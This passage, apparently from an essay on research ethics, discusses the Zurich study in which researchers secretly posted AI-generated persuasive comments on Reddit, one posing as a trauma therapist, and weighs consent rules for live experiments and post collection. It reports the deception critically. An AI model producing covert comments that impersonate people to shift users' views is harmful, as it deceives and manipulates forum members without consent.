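The researchers said that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They had read every comment before posting it to check that it wasn't harmful, and they apologised for breaking the rule but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that a university ethics committee had approved the work and that it could help communities protect themselves from malicious uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.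 Their argument is serious because people who use AI to manipulate a forum won't ask for consent, and an experiment whose participants expect AI-written comments may not show how well such manipulation works.

The moderators complained of deception and impersonation. They also objected that the researchers had changed the experiment without a further ethics review, according to a copy of their post in the AI Incident Database. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the community is happy to help researchers who ask first, but that this team had crossed the line between "simply observing data" and manipulating members. The moderators contrasted the experiment with one by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions to test how persuasive its models were.

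The university initially gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said the risks were minimal and blocking publication would be disproportionate. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university also said its committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding. The committee now plans to review studies more strictly and wants to coordinate with online communities before such experiments, according to Swissinfo.

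According to *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), a Horizons interview on research ethics, researchers may proceed without individual consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Afterwards, they should tell the participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for it, as it would in a school.

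The Zurich experiment does poorly by these standards. The interviewee thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have ruled out a low-risk classification, and nobody asked the moderators. It is less clear whether another method would have worked. OpenAI's offline test deceived no one, but it couldn't show whether people in a live discussion would change their minds.

Collecting old posts is less risky, since it doesn't deceive anyone or alter a discussion. But researchers rarely tell the people who wrote the posts or let them opt out, and contacting everyone behind 100,000 posts would be difficult. Most projects could ask a subreddit's moderators for permission and publish a simple way to request removal. Moderators can't consent for every member, but they are likely to know which threads contain things that people wouldn't want in a dataset.

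Removing comments would also change the list of views. If only three people in a thread argued from experience of abuse, and all three withdrew their comments, the list would lose that argument. A researcher would then have to find it in another thread or hear it from recruited participants, who have agreed to take part.
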